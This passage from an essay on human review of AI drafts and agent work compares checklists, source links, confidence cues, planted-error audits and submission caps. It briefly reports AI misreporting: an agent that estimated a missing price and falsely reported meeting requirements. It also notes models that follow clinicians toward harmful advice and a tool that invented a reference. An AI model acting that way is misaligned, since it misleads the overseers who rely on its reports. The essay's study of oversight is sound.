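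*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the review of text. In it, 214 people judged an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Some participants first identified the assumptions behind the plan, some answered "what if" questions about it, and others did both or neither. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group that did neither.

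A statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results, making the assumptions group the least accurate instead of the most. It also reverses the raw finding that sound drafts were easier to judge than faulty ones. Right and wrong answers may have been swapped in the model. If they were, the questions about assumptions helped participants judge the drafts, but otherwise the questions made them less accurate.

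Another approach is to show people only part of the AI's explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

Before reading a draft, a doctor could list the few facts it must contain. After a consultation, for example, she might type "weight loss, fatigue, new medicine" and then look for all three in the scribe's note. This would take seconds, whereas writing a whole reply before seeing the draft saves no time. It could also reveal an omission, which checking the draft's statements could not. Nobody appears to have tested this method.

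### Linking each sentence to its source

Review requirements assume that reviewers have something to check the AI's output against. Source links, like those in Amazon's HealthScribe, can provide this, but the software has to create accurate links and the organisation has to keep the sources. For a consultation, that means storing the recording.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared source links with other displays. In each of its three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of an AI agent that carried out multi-step tasks by browsing the web.

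In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, a long list of its actions with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Source links could expose this kind of error if the display made it obvious when a figure had no source.

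The second study tried three shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. Participants took nearly nine minutes per task with the checklist and six and a half with each of the other displays.

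One participant objected that citations force reviewers to retrace the agent's steps, so they won't find anything the agent missed. Some participants accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting evidence, much as the dermatology physicians did when citations seemed relevant.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the agent's steps, screenshots and websites. Each participant judged four answers with this new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the old interface and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The counts in the first two rows below can be calculated from the averages reported by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

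| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when recognising a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface, but they were more confident, especially when they were wrong. They also found the errors about 40 seconds faster, though with so few people that difference could be chance.

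The time a review takes indicates little about its quality, since a reviewer can finish fastest by approving everything unread. If reviewers catch the same errors in less time, that is a real improvement, and they could use the time saved to check more. But a manager has to know what share of errors reviewers catch before treating a faster review as a better one.

Confidence helps show which reviews need a second check only if reviewers are more confident when they are right. With the new interface, reviewers who missed a wrong answer were on average more confident than those who recognised one. A manager who sent only low-confidence reviews to a second person would have sent more of the good ones. Similarly, participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues considered the "what if" questions more helpful, but those who answered them accepted the most faulty drafts.

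The design may have encouraged this confidence. The researchers put a green tick on the checklist beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. A better checklist might help reviewers more. The participants could also use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that hurried reviewers would get.

### Marking uncertain passages

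Software could also highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong, so that reviewers spend their time on those. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up trial mentioned earlier, tested something similar for diagnoses. Its warnings showed a figure for the model's usual accuracy and a colour for the model's confidence in each case. Physicians scored higher, but they received both cues together, so the trial can't show how much the colours contributed.

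In the meal experiment, by contrast, showing the AI's confidence when it was uncertain made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone. Kelley and colleagues report that several other designs, including specific warnings and a display that leads the user from a warning to a check, often improve error detection or speed.

Flags can also draw reviewers' attention away from the rest of the text. In an invented example, flags cover 30 of the 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, and reviewers catch 80% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the others. They catch 26 errors, or 52%. Flags would therefore help a careless team that used to catch 35% of all errors but hurt a careful team that used to catch 60%. Flags would also seldom reveal omissions.

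### A checker who has not seen the reasoning

A second person is most useful if they don't start from the author's argument. In the agent studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants also recognised the fewest errors with the flowchart, the display that showed the process most prominently.

The same studies contain evidence against hiding the process. Some participants found an error because a step was missing, and several felt lost without the context. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports on an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists did best when a language model showed step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses from the model made them more likely to follow its wrong suggestions.

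A sensible compromise is to give the checker the request, the conclusions and the sources, and to reveal the reasoning only after the checker has recorded a verdict. A lawyer checking a colleague's brief could receive a list of legal claims with their citations, read the decisions, and then read the argument. This requires a second professional, which a solo practice doesn't have.

An AI checker may also need to work without seeing the clinician's conclusion first. As its title indicates, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) is about models that follow the clinician's lead toward both good and bad advice. A doctor who asks a model to confirm her diagnosis may therefore get a less independent second opinion than one who gives it only the patient's symptoms.

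### Planting errors to measure detection

These changes are of little use to an organisation that can't tell whether they catch more errors. Random samples of finished work are a poor way to measure this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items have defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would lower the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

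An organisation can instead plant known errors. Suppose a clinic plants 40 errors in the 1,000 drafts its reviewers handle in a month, and they catch 14. The detection rate is 35%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 50%. This estimate is imprecise, but the clinic can already use it to make several decisions.

It can stop claiming that review removes most errors, since even the top of the interval is only half. It can also use its correction records to estimate how many errors reviewers missed. If they corrected 15 real errors that month, a detection rate of 35% suggests that the drafts contained about 43 and that 28 went out. The ends of the interval give estimates of 15 and 53 missed errors.

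The clinic learns more if it plants ten errors of each of four kinds. Suppose reviewers catch 8 contradictions, 4 fabrications, 2 misrepresentations and no omissions. The clinic could then require a list of key facts before the doctor opens the draft, or stop using the software for consultations where an omission would be dangerous. Either would be better than telling everyone to read more carefully. With only ten omissions planted, the true detection rate for them could still be as high as about 30%.

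After changing the process, the clinic can repeat the audit. If reviewers now catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but catching 18 would be only weak evidence of improvement. To detect an improvement from 35% to 45% reliably, the clinic would need about 375 planted errors in each audit.

The 35% may overstate the share of errors reviewers catch in everyday work. Adding 40 errors to 50 real ones nearly doubles the error rate, and people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. Reviewers who know about the audit may be more alert, and invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The clinic also needs to record every planted error and remove it before the message is sent, or the audit could injure a patient. If ten doctors share the 40 errors, four each is far too few to judge any doctor individually.

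### Full checks for risky drafts and samples of the rest

Reviewers who don't have time to check every draft thoroughly can do so for the high-stakes drafts and sample the others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drafts are high-stakes and contain 20 of the 50 errors, and the reviewers have 2,000 minutes. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, then under Lijo's formula, spending two minutes on every draft would catch about 7 of the errors in the high-stakes drafts and 10 of the others.

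If reviewers spend 12 minutes on each high-risk draft and 10 minutes on each of 80 ordinary drafts chosen at random, they catch about 18 errors in the high-risk drafts and 2 in the ordinary ones. The total rises only from 17 to 20, and eight more errors remain in the ordinary drafts, but far fewer remain in the high-risk ones. Checking the random sample prevents few errors, but reviewers can use it to estimate how many errors the unchecked drafts contain and to see whether the sorting has put risky drafts in the wrong group.

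Sorting by risk is the weak point, because recognising the risk is part of the skill that reviewers are supposed to supply. In the patient-message experiment, the child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis could easily have gone into the ordinary group as a case of stomach flu.

Some rules also leave little room for sampling, though the ABA's opinion is more flexible. Texas's SB 1188 requires review of every record it covers, and a California clinic that sampled its messages would have to label any it didn't review.

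### Workload limits and logs

Limiting the number of drafts per reviewer leaves time to check each one properly. The patent-office evidence that Naito cites suggests that such limits matter, but no trial seems to have tested one on professionals reviewing AI drafts. If a hospital's doctors reach their limit on Friday and leave a message until Monday, the delay may do more harm than skimming it would have, so the hospital needs spare staff as well as a limit.

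Logs can show whether reviewers opened the sources and how long they spent on each draft. In the agent studies, some participants believed they had checked thoroughly but had missed information, and several didn't open all the screenshots that supported a statement. A log would have shown which screenshots they hadn't opened. But if managers reward clicks, reviewers will learn to click without reading. Detailed logs also put employees under close surveillance.

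A log doesn't give the reviewer the authority to stop a document from being sent. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that prevents the next step. The clerk in the Louisiana case could only record a rejection. Software could block anyone from sending the final version until the reviewer approves it, and cancel the approval if the text changes. This would slow urgent work and prevent only the errors that the reviewer notices.

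### Alternatives to reviewing generated text

One alternative is for a person to write and AI to check. Nolan and Burke suggest that language models may be best suited to helping clinicians review and improve their own notes. The doctor forms her own view before the software can influence it, and the model might flag an allergy she forgot to include. But Nolan and Burke tested transcription, not this use, so their suggestion is an opinion.

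The doctor would lose the time that drafting was supposed to save and have to deal with false alarms. The model should comment on the text without changing it, because a tool that Topaz used only to polish his commentary added an invented reference.

An organisation could also restrict AI drafting to tasks that take less time to check than to write. It might allow an AI scribe for long consultations and forbid drafts of one-line replies about prescriptions. This avoids drafts that save no time, but the organisation would have to time careful checks for each task, and time them again as the software improves. Some clinicians would object that even drafts that save no time make their work less tiring. The restriction also works only if people obey it, and the intern who used ChatGPT in a federal judge's chambers had no permission to do so.

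The third alternative, which Naito proposed in August 2026, limits how much material reaches reviewers without judging its quality. It is for institutions where almost anyone can submit, such as courts, patent offices and journals. The institution scores each submission on countable features, such as pages, claims and cited references, to estimate how much work it will cause. It caps the total it admits for review, and submissions above the cap face an extra requirement, such as a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity.

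Naito's case for this rests on growth. If capacity stays the same, the number of years until the workload exceeds it is

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

where s is capacity divided by the present workload and g is the workload's annual growth. A patent office with twice the capacity it needs, whose workload grows by 30% a year, has 2.6 years. Doubling its staff adds only another 2.6. Halving the growth rate to 15% gives it about five years from the start without hiring anyone. Some institutions already limit submissions by number. In 2026 arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month.

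The proposal is still untested. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed figures, it delays the overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. In most runs, that advantage disappears if the effect on workload fades within about six years. Naito presents the proposal as a way to postpone the overload, and excludes hospitals with a fixed medical staff because those hospitals control their own caseload.

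A page count can't distinguish a careful long brief from a careless one, so people who write complex work honestly would be penalized for other people's excess. Rich litigants could absorb the cost, but a tenant facing eviction can't wait. Naito replies that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing, and that the aim is to put a price on reviewers' time, not to exclude anyone. That answer is reasonable for a patent application but not for an urgent motion. The cap also doesn't help reviewers spot errors in the submissions it admits, and a two-page motion that cites one invented case would fall well under it.
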